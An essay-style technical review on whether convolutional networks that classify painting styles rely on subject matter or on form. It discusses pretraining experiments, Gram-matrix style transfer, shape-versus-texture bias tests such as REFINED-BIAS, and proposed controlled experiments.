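If pretraining on photographs of objects seriously hurt style classification, a different kind of pretraining should improve it. Cetinić, Lipić and Grgić (2018) tested this in *Fine-tuning Convolutional Neural Networks for fine art classification*, and the full results are in a thesis by Cetinić (2019), *Računalno otkrivanje stilskih obilježja slikarskih djela* ("Computational detection of stylistic properties of paintings"). They fine-tuned each of five networks with the same architecture, a close relative of AlexNet, on WikiArt to name 27 styles, 23 painters or 10 genres. The genres are mostly kinds of subject, such as landscape and portrait.

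| What the network had learned | Photographs in that training | Style | Painter | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and scenes | 3.5 million | 56.3% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| Positive or negative feeling (after objects) | 1,269 | 55.8% | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| Objects | 1.2 million | 54.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| How memorable a picture is (after objects and scenes) | 60,000 | 52.6% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Photographic style | 80,000 | 50.7% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

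Cetinić and colleagues conclude that pretraining for scenes or for sentiment works better than pretraining for objects. For style, the advantage is only about two points. The network in the first row was trained on objects as well as scenes, with nearly three times as many photographs as the object network, and no network was trained on scenes alone, so the effect of scenes can't be isolated. The sentiment result is stranger, because that network differs from the object network only in having also been trained on 1,269 pictures from Twitter. Each combination has only one score, so a lucky training run could explain the difference, although the sentiment network did better than the object network on every task in the table.

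The network in the bottom row, trained on appearance labels such as Hazy and Noir that Karayev and colleagues collected from Flickr, was the worst starting point for all three tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that labels about appearance produce a better start. Cetinić suggests that photographic and art-historical style are too different, and notes that the network was right only 39% of the time on its original task.

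Cetinić also varied how many layers to retrain on the paintings, which gives a rough test of whether the inherited features suit subject matter better than form. Starting from the network for objects and scenes, training only the final layer gave an accuracy of 51.6% for style and 75.4% for genre. Training more layers raised these to at best 57.0% and 77.7%, removing similar shares of the errors, about 11% for style and 9% for genre. Fine-tuning removed 22% of the errors in identifying painters, and 44% on a separate collection of black-and-white prints by 210 artists. The frozen features seem poor at distinguishing individual artists, especially without colour, but no worse suited to style than to subject.

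This also makes Gonthier and colleagues' 30.95% weaker evidence against frozen features. Sabatelli, Kestemont and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Transfer Learning for Art Classification Problems* that frozen scores depend heavily on the network and on how the researcher trains the last layer. They tested four ImageNet networks on the Rijksmuseum's collection. Frozen features were good for identifying an object's material (87% to 92%) but much worse for identifying its artist. The frozen VGG19 still identified 38% of the artists correctly, against 45% after fine-tuning, while a frozen Xception, another convolutional network, identified only 11%, though both had learned the same objects from the same photographs. On a smaller collection from Antwerp, the frozen Xception identified 49% of artists, so its low score on the Rijksmuseum's collection can't simply mean that object training had removed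 the information it needed to identify them.

Sabatelli and colleagues then tested museum pretraining on the Antwerp collection. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on the Rijksmuseum's works outperformed those trained on ImageNet alone. After fine-tuning, they were 0.3 to 6.4 points better at identifying artists. The two museums' collections had no artists in common, so the networks had learned something that was not specific to the Rijksmuseum's artists.

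They propose that this something is attention to detail, and compare it with the method of the nineteenth-century connoisseur Giovanni Morelli, who attributed paintings by small habits such as the way an artist shaped ears and hands. Their evidence is a few heat maps. After museum training, the bright regions in the pictures of buildings moved from the architecture to the people at the bottom. In a picture of a church window, the caption printed underneath also lit up. People are subject matter, and a caption is a clue to what kind of museum object the image shows. Neither is much like the habits Morelli studied, and heat maps can't separate a figure from the way the artist drew it, so the claim about detail remains a guess.

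Cetinić's thesis gives more direct, though still informal, evidence that fine-tuning can redirect inherited features. In a handful of examples, a network fine-tuned on genres retrieved paintings with motifs and layout similar to those of a given painting, whereas one fine-tuned on styles retrieved paintings with similar brushwork. On 100 random paintings, however, the features of each fine-tuned network were still closest to those of the network it had started from.

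### Why better accuracy is not evidence of reliance on objects

Object pretraining reliably improves accuracy at naming styles, and Elgammal and colleagues found the same advantage in all their networks. The improvement could come from recognising objects, but pretraining on a million photographs also gives a network well-made filters for edges, colours, curves and surfaces, which it may not be able to learn from a small collection of paintings.

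Gonthier and colleagues' four networks allow an estimate of how much the early and later layers contribute to the gain from ImageNet training. Replacing random weights with ImageNet weights in the early layers alone raised accuracy from 45.3% to 50.4%. Using ImageNet weights throughout raised it to 55.2%. About half the gain therefore came from the early layers, which respond to simple patterns and could help the network recognize form as well as subject matter. The other half came from later layers, which contain detectors of objects but also of texture and material. The split is approximate because the training settings differed between the networks. Elgammal and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on art might overtake the fine-tuned ones if it had enough paintings, which would be odd if the fine-tuned networks' advantage came from recognizing objects.

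A decisive experiment would hold the architecture, the number of pretraining images and the training settings constant, and vary only the pretraining.

| Pretraining | Pictures | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Photographs of objects | Object names |
| Scene | Photographs of places | Scene names |
| Self-supervised | The same photographs of objects | None |
| Art only | Artworks | None |

In self-supervised training, the network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as recognising that two crops come from the same picture. Comparing the first and third rows would isolate the effect of object names, since the photographs are identical, and comparing the third and fourth would isolate the effect of training on photographs. Using style labels to train the art-only network would spoil the comparison, because they would already have rewarded the network for learning the subjects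 that go with each style.

The researcher would then fine-tune all four networks on the same paintings and test them on a set balanced by subject. The important result is the gap in accuracy between typical and untypical subjects, $t - u$ in the earlier example, rather than overall accuracy. If training on object names tilts the features towards content, the gap should be largest in the object network and smaller in the self-supervised one. If all four have the same large gap, the paintings used for fine-tuning are more likely to be the cause than the pretraining. The researcher could test that directly by repeating the experiment with fine-tuning paintings that are also balanced by subject.

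The test set would have to be large. With 1,000 typical and 1,000 untypical pictures and accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error on one network's gap is about 4 points, almost as wide as the range of style scores in Cetinić's comparison. With 5,000 of each, it is about 2 points. Each network would also need several training runs, because Gonthier and colleagues' detectors varied so much between runs.

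Keeping the training settings constant is essential because they can affect what a network relies on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested two networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, on photographs. One was trained in the standard way and the other with a modern recipe, and the modern one depended much less on small-scale shape. The study attributes this to the training, probably to stronger regularisation (penalties and random disturbances that discourage memorising), more varied alterations of the pictures and a longer schedule. If a researcher downloaded a network trained to name objects and a self-supervised one, any difference in what the two rely on could therefore come from the training settings rather than the object names.

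## Can form be separated from content inside a network trained on objects?

After fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether a painting classifier's sensitivity to form comes from the paintings or from the earlier object training. Neural style transfer avoids this problem because it does not retrain the object-trained network. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) started with a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen and computed new pictures that look as if Turner, van Gogh or Munch had painted the scene. The houses stay in place, while the colours and strokes come from a painting.

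### How style transfer works

The network was VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. For one of its layers, let $F_{ik}$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $k$ in the new picture, and $P_{ik}$ the response in the photograph. The content loss measures how far the two differ:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik} - P_{ik})^2$$

For style, Gatys and colleagues used the correlations between channels, which they collected in a table called the Gram matrix:

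$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. Suppose a layer has four positions, channel 1 responds to short dabs of paint with the values (1, 0, 1, 0), and channel 2 responds to orange with (1, 0, 0, 1). Then $G_{11} = G_{22} = 2$, and $G_{12} = 1$ because only the first position has an orange dab. If the orange were at positions 1 and 3 instead, every dab would be orange and $G_{12}$ would rise to 2.

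Reversing the order of the positions in both channels gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). This moves the orange dab to the other end of the picture but leaves $G$ unchanged. The content loss between the two arrangements is 2. The Gram matrix therefore keeps local colour and pattern but discards layout, which is a large part of composition. Moving a group of figures from the left of a canvas to the right would hardly change the matrix. Li and colleagues later proved that matching Gram matrices amounts to matching the distributions of features in two pictures, as *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) recounts.

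If $A^l$ is the painting's Gram matrix at layer $l$, which has $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, the style loss is

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij})^2$$

where $w_l$ is the weight given to the layer. The program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels, much as in feature visualisation, to reduce both losses together:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

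Raising the content weight $\alpha$ relative to the style weight $\beta$ makes the riverfront easier to recognise but the painter's style harder to recognise. Usually no picture matches both the content and the style perfectly, and Gatys and colleagues concede that the two "cannot be completely disentangled".

The method took content from the tenth convolutional layer and style from five layers ranging from the first to the thirteenth, so the common summary that style comes from early layers and content from late ones is not quite right. Style differs from content in that it ignores where features appear in the image.

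### What it shows about training on objects

A VGG-19 trained on objects evidently still encodes much of a painting's surface, since the program used its activations to reproduce van Gogh's strokes. Gatys and colleagues suggest that object training itself may explain this, because separating an object's identity from its appearance would help a network recognise it.

Experiments with untrained networks make that explanation doubtful. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) generated textures using Gram matrices. Their method failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial. But *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reported both texture synthesis and style transfer with an untrained VGG. Its method tried several sets of random weights for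 each layer and kept the one that best reconstructed the target image. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) considered this selection an unfair advantage. They used purely random weights, and their untrained VGG still transferred style about as well as the trained one.

ResNet-50 did badly even when trained. Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Large values build up from layer to layer until a few channels dominate the Gram matrix, so the program copies a few patterns and neglects the rest. Removing the connections greatly improved the results, and adding them to a VGG-like network made its results much worse.

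So architecture seems to matter more than training for style transfer. Successful style transfer shows that a network preserves surface information, but training on objects contributes little to that success. ResNet-50's failure doesn't show that it has lost information about brushwork, because smoothing its activations before computing the Gram matrices improved the pictures considerably.

### "Style" as the procedure defines it

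The Gram matrix is one definition of style, and it happens to produce convincing pictures. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) acknowledge that a painting's style may also include its composition and even its choice of subject. They point out that nobody can render a picture in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night* without adding structures that resemble the stars.

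Such motifs get into the style representation because its units cover large regions of the picture. A unit in the deepest style layer covers a region 156 pixels wide, and the pictures were about 512 pixels wide, so a whole star or a small figure fits inside. The Gram matrix discards the positions of the stars but still records their presence.

Deep Gram matrices contain a lot of information about subject matter. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct name was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The parts of an object are apparently enough to identify it, even if their arrangement is lost. A style classifier that does well with deep Gram features may therefore be using subject matter such as ponds and faces. Features from the earliest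 layers are less prone to this problem because their units cover too few pixels to show an object.

Later work has tried to restore some of the layout. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) addresses structure that extends across a picture, and *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) computes separate Gram matrices for local regions.

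Even as a measure of texture, the Gram matrix is incomplete. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 object-trained networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven. A clustering program then sorted each network's matrices into 47 groups. Knowing a picture's group gave at most about 2.7 bits of information about its human label; a perfect match would give 5.5 bits. A classifier trained on the labels would probably recover more, but distances between Gram matrices don't follow human categories closely.

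A single Gram matrix also describes one painting, whereas a style spans many. Sanakoyeu, Kotovenko and colleagues (2018), in *A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer*, averaged the matrices of van Gogh's works and got blurred, implausible pictures. They also tested style transfer with a network trained from scratch to recognise 624 WikiArt artists. For 18 of these artists, they made 300 stylised pictures each from photographs and counted how often the network classified them as the intended artist's work.

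| Pictures | Assigned to the intended artist |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 0.2% |
| Photographs restyled with Gram matrices | 14.7% |
| Photographs restyled with Sanakoyeu and colleagues' method | 39.3% |
| Real paintings by the artists | 61.6% |

The restyled photographs still show the original scenes, so the rise from 0.2% to 14.7% must come mostly from the surface, with perhaps some help from stray motifs. The network was therefore evidently using some form. The remaining gap is harder to interpret. Part of it could arise because photographs lack the artists' usual subjects and compositions. But Sanakoyeu and colleagues' own method, which learns from a group of related paintings instead of one Gram matrix, did far better when also restyling photographs, so the Gram matrix probably misses some of the form that the network uses. Three art historians also preferred their method. When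 picking the best of seven versions of each picture, they chose that method's 49.5% of the time and the Gram version 17.8%.

(Researchers have also used style transfer to make test pictures in which shape and texture point to different objects.)

### Do Gram features predict style labels?

Gatys and colleagues conjectured that Gram matrices would classify paintings by style better than the raw activations that Karayev and colleagues had used. If they were right, style labels would seem to depend more on local colour and pattern than on where things are in the painting.

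Johnson (2016), in *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style*, tried Gram features on 76,449 paintings, mostly from WikiArt, with 70 style labels. Johnson computed the features at the same five layers of VGG-19 and trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each layer's features.

| Classifier | Width covered by each unit | Accuracy |
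|---|---|---|
| Gram features, layer 1 | 3 pixels | 27.8% |
| Gram features, layer 3 | 10 pixels | 29.0% |
| Gram features, layer 5 | 24 pixels | 33.5% |
| Gram features, layer 9 | 68 pixels | 9.8% |
| Gram features, layer 13 | 156 pixels | 10.2% |
| All five layers, linear classifier | up to 156 pixels | 13.2% |
| Convolutional network trained from scratch | | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned | | 37.0% |

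Much of what predicts a style label is local. The units in the top row cover three pixels and can detect little beyond colours and the finest edges, yet their correlations predicted style as well as a whole network trained from scratch. With 24-pixel units and almost no information about layout, the forest came within 3.5 points of the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

It is not necessarily form, because Johnson did not balance the subjects across styles. Landscapes contain greens and blues whatever the brushwork, and a 24-pixel patch can show leaves or ripples.

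The collapse in the deeper layers probably has more to do with the classifier than with style. Each of these layers gave 130,816 features, nearly twice the number of training paintings, and a random forest can easily miss a few useful features among so many. In de Paolis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gram matrices from deeper layers matched human texture labels better. Johnson also admits in *Towards the Algorithmic Detection of Artistic Style* (2019) that hardware limits probably left the linear classifier poorly tuned.

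Johnson concludes that the Gram matrix doesn't quite capture what art historians mean by style. That may be true, but the accuracies can't establish it, because the ResNet-50 had a different architecture and was further trained on paintings. Testing the conclusion would require training the forests on ordinary activations from the same layers, which Johnson did not do.

Alkofer (2021) came closer in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks To Compare Paintings By Style*. Alkofer sorted over 80,000 WikiArt paintings in 27 styles into 128 clusters and measured the share of paintings whose style was the most common one in their cluster.

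| Representation | Share matching their cluster's main style |
|---|---|
| Gram features, VGG-19 trained on objects | 21% |
| Gram features, ResNet-34 trained on artists and periods | 40% |
| Ordinary activations, the same ResNet-34 | 38% |

The abstract gives slightly higher figures. The object-trained network's score is weaker than it looks, because even random clusters would score at least the share of the largest style, Impressionism, which makes up about 16% of the paintings in a standard version of WikiArt.

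Training on art nearly doubled the score, though Alkofer changed the architecture at the same time. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a ResNet should, if anything, produce worse Gram matrices than a VGG, so the training is the more likely cause. But the training added information about content as well as form. Given an abstract painting, the art-trained network retrieved others with similar colours and fine, repetitive brushwork, but given a medieval scene, it retrieved more medieval scenes with groups of people against the sky.

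Within the art-trained network, Gram features scored only two points higher than ordinary activations. Training on art may have already made local form easy to read from the activations, so the correlations had little to add. Or the comparison may have hardly tested layout. A ResNet normally averages each channel over the whole picture before its last layer. If this one did, its ordinary activations had discarded most of the composition, as Gram features do.

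Other comparisons disagree about how good Gram features are:

- Chu and Wu (2016), in *Deep Correlation Features for Image Style Classification*, found that correlation features clearly outperformed activations from the fully connected layers near the output. They tested 19,797 paintings in 17 styles and 15,357 works by 104 artists.
- Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, searched 80,096 WikiArt images for works by the same artist. The closest match was correct 25.9% of the time with VGG Gram features and 44.0% with DINO, a transformer trained without labels.

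The choice of baseline may explain much of this. Fully connected layers are the most specialised for naming objects in an object-trained network, so correlations that outperform them may still be no better than ordinary activations from earlier layers. Somepalli and colleagues used only the Gram matrix of the last layer, where subject matter is easiest to detect and where Johnson's forests did badly.

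Sun, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Convolution Neural Networks With Two Pathways for Image Style Recognition*, trained a standard object pathway together with one that outputs Gram matrices. On paintings and on two collections of photographs, the combination did much better than either pathway alone. Something besides local pattern therefore helps predict style labels, though the object pathway could have contributed subject matter, layout or both. *Automatic analysis of artistic paintings using information-based measures* (2021) suggests that layout may help. Adding measures of a painting's complexity to a classifier based on Gram features raised its accuracy for both style and artist, by 2.8 points for style. The most useful of these measured complexity region by region.

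Researchers still use Gram distances to measure changes in colour, texture and brushstrokes, as in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026). But newer methods, such as *StyleDecoupler* (2026), separate style from content in the representations of vision-language models.

A fair test of the conjecture would use one frozen network, one layer and one kind of classifier, and change only how the activations are summarised. If Gram features did as well as the full maps with their positions, layout would add little that the classifier could use to predict style labels. If they did worse, composition or the arrangement of the subject would matter. The paintings would have to be balanced by subject, because a Gram matrix records the ripples on a pond and the strokes that depict them as the same local pattern.

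## When shape and texture point to different answers, which does the network follow?

A style-transfer program can keep the outline of a cat but replace its fur with elephant skin. Shape and texture then point to different labels, and the network's answer shows which one it followed for that picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) and gave it to both people and networks.

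### The cat with elephant skin

The study started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. It also used 48 texture pictures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no characteristic surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture filled with bottles. All four networks in the study had to classify all of these pictures correctly, so that later errors could not be due to a network's failure to recognise the originals. Style transfer then combined the shapes and textures into 1,280 pictures.

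Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions did not favour shape or texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues converted the 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. They left out the 80 pictures in which both cues came from one category, and scored the rest by

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

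where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (Inception V1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People called the hybrid a cat, and the networks mostly called it an elephant. This difference depends partly on how the pictures are made. When Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the shape of an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer, people still favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly.

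To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, Geirhos et al. repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This made texture useless for identifying the object but mostly preserved its larger contours. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn either preference, and training on ordinary photographs evidently encourages reliance on texture.

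### What produces the preference for texture?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated the cause in more detail. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict pictures, once to name the shape and once to name the texture. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks were equally solvable. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which shows that convolutional networks have no general difficulty with shape.

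How the training photographs are prepared strongly affects whether a network follows shape or texture. Researchers normally train on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small from a photograph of a cat may show plenty of fur but only a fragment of the outline, so texture is the more reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with larger crops and other changes, adding them one at a time.

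| Training photographs (changes accumulate) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

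The final network mostly classifies images by shape, although it was never trained on repainted photographs. It is also 5.5 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, so texture must be a useful cue in them.

The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to name objects had a shape bias of 21.9%, compared with 32.3% for one trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But when Hermann and colleagues trained a network on object names with SimCLR's alterations, it reached 40.4%. This comparison holds the photographs and their preparation constant, much like the experiment needed to test whether object names bias a network towards content. The names seem to matter less than the alterations, at least for shape and texture.

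Changing the architecture didn't remove the preference for texture either. AlexNet generally matched the shape more often than ResNet-50 did, and among 16 accurate networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention, in which the weights depend on the picture, left the shape bias about the same (20.2%, compared with 23.2% with convolutions).

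A network that prefers texture can still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen, texture-biased networks to identify the shape or texture of the conflict pictures. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional stage, the probes reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50, they reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Accuracy for shape fell after ResNet-50's final pooling step and in AlexNet's last layers, which suggests that these networks discard some shape information just before the output.

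*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) divides a representation of the same pictures into a content part and a style part, then finds each picture's nearest neighbours in each. Neighbours tend to share a shape in the content part and a texture in the style part. However, both parts matched textures well, so the content part evidently still contains a good deal of information about texture.

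### Training on an infant's view of the world

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gradually changed the training photographs to imitate how human vision develops. Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour and miss faint contrasts. Lu and colleagues fitted curves to measurements of these three abilities from birth to age 25, then processed the photographs to match. In one version, each pass through the photographs corresponded to two months of life. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each photograph into coarser and finer wave patterns and deleted those too faint for a person of the simulated age to see.

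Simulating the stages of visual development while training ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs raised its shape bias from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The 0.70 version was also slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%), while a version with a shape bias of 0.83 was 4.3 points less accurate. The development of contrast sensitivity had the largest effect. Simulating it alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for the development of sharp vision alone. When the stages were shuffled, the network chose the shape answer less often.

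Lu and colleagues also found that a high shape bias can be misleading. They tested networks on scenes whose parts form an abstract shape that a viewer sees only by taking in the whole layout. A standard ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of pictures. A network trained on repainted photographs reached only 14.3%, despite its high score on the conflict test, while the best network trained on the infant schedule reached 36.2%. A network can apparently ignore texture in a cat-elephant hybrid and still depend on local pieces of contour. This matters for composition, which depends on relations across the whole picture.

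### Is the shape-bias score reliable?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question both the pictures and the score. They argue that the shape and texture cues are not fully separated. If style transfer preserved shape, a network's accuracy on the shapes in each category should correlate with its accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. It correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, so the pictures convey local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, which should not happen if the textures contain no shape. The correlation is to be expected where a texture is made of many whole objects, such as bottles, because those objects have shapes.

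One cue can also hide the other. When style transfer covers a keyboard with elephant skin, the keys become unrecognisable, so the answer "elephant" is hardly evidence that the network relies on texture more than shape. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict pictures, the participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Hermann and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the original data, where even people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to name the texture did so correctly only 14.2% of the time. The human figure of 95.9% therefore partly reflects textures that people could not identify.

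Another problem is that the scoring considers only 16 categories. Suppose a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbit is not on the list, so the answer is recorded as "cat" and counted as a shape match. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of the networks' labels, convolutional networks matched the shape in an average of 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the matches rises from 0.16 to 0.40 solely because of the restriction.

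Even with sound counts, a ratio hides how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2%, and another that is right 80% and 20% of the time:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

Shape bias is a ratio, so two networks can have the same shape bias even if one is ten times as accurate on both cues. The ratio can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

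### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, with 300 pictures in each. A shape picture contains only white contours on black. For a texture picture, a program cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so the outline disappears.

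A network ranks all its labels for each picture, and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$. Its sensitivity to shape is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ shape pictures, and its sensitivity to texture is the same average over the texture pictures:

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad S_{\text{texture}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

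$$\text{texture preference} = \frac{S_{\text{texture}}}{S_{\text{shape}} + S_{\text{texture}}}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three pictures would give a sensitivity of about 0.50, with the rank of 2 contributing much more than the rank of 100. The preference is still a ratio, so it would be the same for sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 as for 0.8 and 0.2. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities alongside the preference.

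People find the new pictures much clearer. The agreement figures below are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Pictures | Cue | People's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict test | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Conflict test | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |

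For a standard ResNet-50, the measured texture preference falls from 0.77 on the conflict test to 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS. (The published sensitivities, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) The network therefore shows practically no preference on REFINED-BIAS, which agrees with what *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* found by weakening one cue at a time.

The separate sensitivities also show that the old score, shape bias, can be high in a network that is not good at recognising contours. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. One ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 0.74 on the conflict test, but its sensitivity to shape was only 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the standard network.

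But the two tests measure different things, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.49 does not show that the original result was wrong. Because no picture in REFINED-BIAS contains a conflict, a network could recognise contours and patches equally well on their own and still answer "elephant" whenever both appear together. Kim and colleagues argue that pure cues give a better-grounded measure of preference, since failure to recognise a muddled cue can't distort it. That is a real advantage, but in the terms used earlier, their test measures which information a network can use, while a conflict test measures which it prefers.

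The balance also depends on the choice of categories, since the shape pictures and the texture pictures show different things. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, the test no longer detected the expected effects of training methods that encourage networks to use shape. They acknowledge that their contours may not capture depth or viewpoint, that the textures may retain traces of shape, and that 20 categories are few.

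### What carries over to paintings

No score on the conflict test can show a preference for form, because both possible answers to the hybrid picture, "cat" and "elephant", name something depicted. Elephant skin is as much subject matter as a cat's outline, so a network that follows the skin's texture is using another way to recognise animals, which is different from relying on brushwork.

Some remedies for texture bias may make a network worse at recognising form. Repainting the ImageNet photographs trained ResNet-50 to ignore a painter's colours and strokes. Hermann and colleagues' colour distortion, blur and noise similarly train networks to ignore colour and fine surface detail. These networks might start out relying more on subject matter than an ordinary one does, but nobody could tell this from their shape bias alone.

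Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters cover wider regions, which encourages the use of shape. They trained only a new final layer. The shape-oriented network was better at naming what sketches depict (57.6% against 54.5%) and at classifying anime faces (75.1% against 70.8%), but far worse at classifying dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). A preference for shape might similarly help a network recognise the subject of a painting, and so use the subject as a clue to style, but the experiment didn't test style labels.

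Fine-tuning may change a network's preference for shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary and repainted photographs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs alone. Using the conflict test, Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias as 0.37 before the fine-tuning and 0.23 afterwards, almost the same as the 0.22 of a standard network. If one more round of training can undo most of a preference, an ImageNet network's score is a poor guide to the preference of a painting classifier built from it.

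### A conflict test for a style classifier

A proper test would combine the typical subject of one style with the manner of another. One picture might show an Impressionist's lily pond with smooth Baroque modelling and deep shadow, and its counterpart a Baroque Crucifixion in broken Impressionist strokes. If $N_{\text{form}}$ counts the answers that match the manner and $N_{\text{subject}}$ those that match the style to which the subject usually belongs, then

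$$\text{form preference} = \frac{N_{\text{form}}}{N_{\text{form}} + N_{\text{subject}}}$$

The researcher should let the classifier assign any of its style labels, and should report the manner and subject matches as shares of all the pictures. If the labels match the manner for 30 of 100 pictures, the subject for 10 and neither for 60, the form preference is 30 out of 40, or 0.75, but the main finding is that most of the labels match neither.

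The test also needs pictures without a conflict, such as a lily pond repainted in the manner of a different Impressionist. If the classifier fails on these too, the repainting has probably damaged them. People should be able to name the subject and the manner separately. Varying the strength of each cue would also help, since the hypothetical network described earlier changed its answer for a street once the strokes were pronounced enough. The program that makes the pictures should not depend on the kind of network being tested. Hermann and colleagues point out that the original conflict pictures have this fault, because they were made with style transfer, which uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network.

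Such pictures are hard to make, because a stronger style tends to obscure the subject. *Arbitrary Style Transfer via Multi-Adaptation Network* (2020) scores restyled pictures with one classifier for the artist and another for the content. The method with the best content score (42.0%) had the worst artist score (55.7%). Another method's content score was only 22.8%, close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing among the five content classes.

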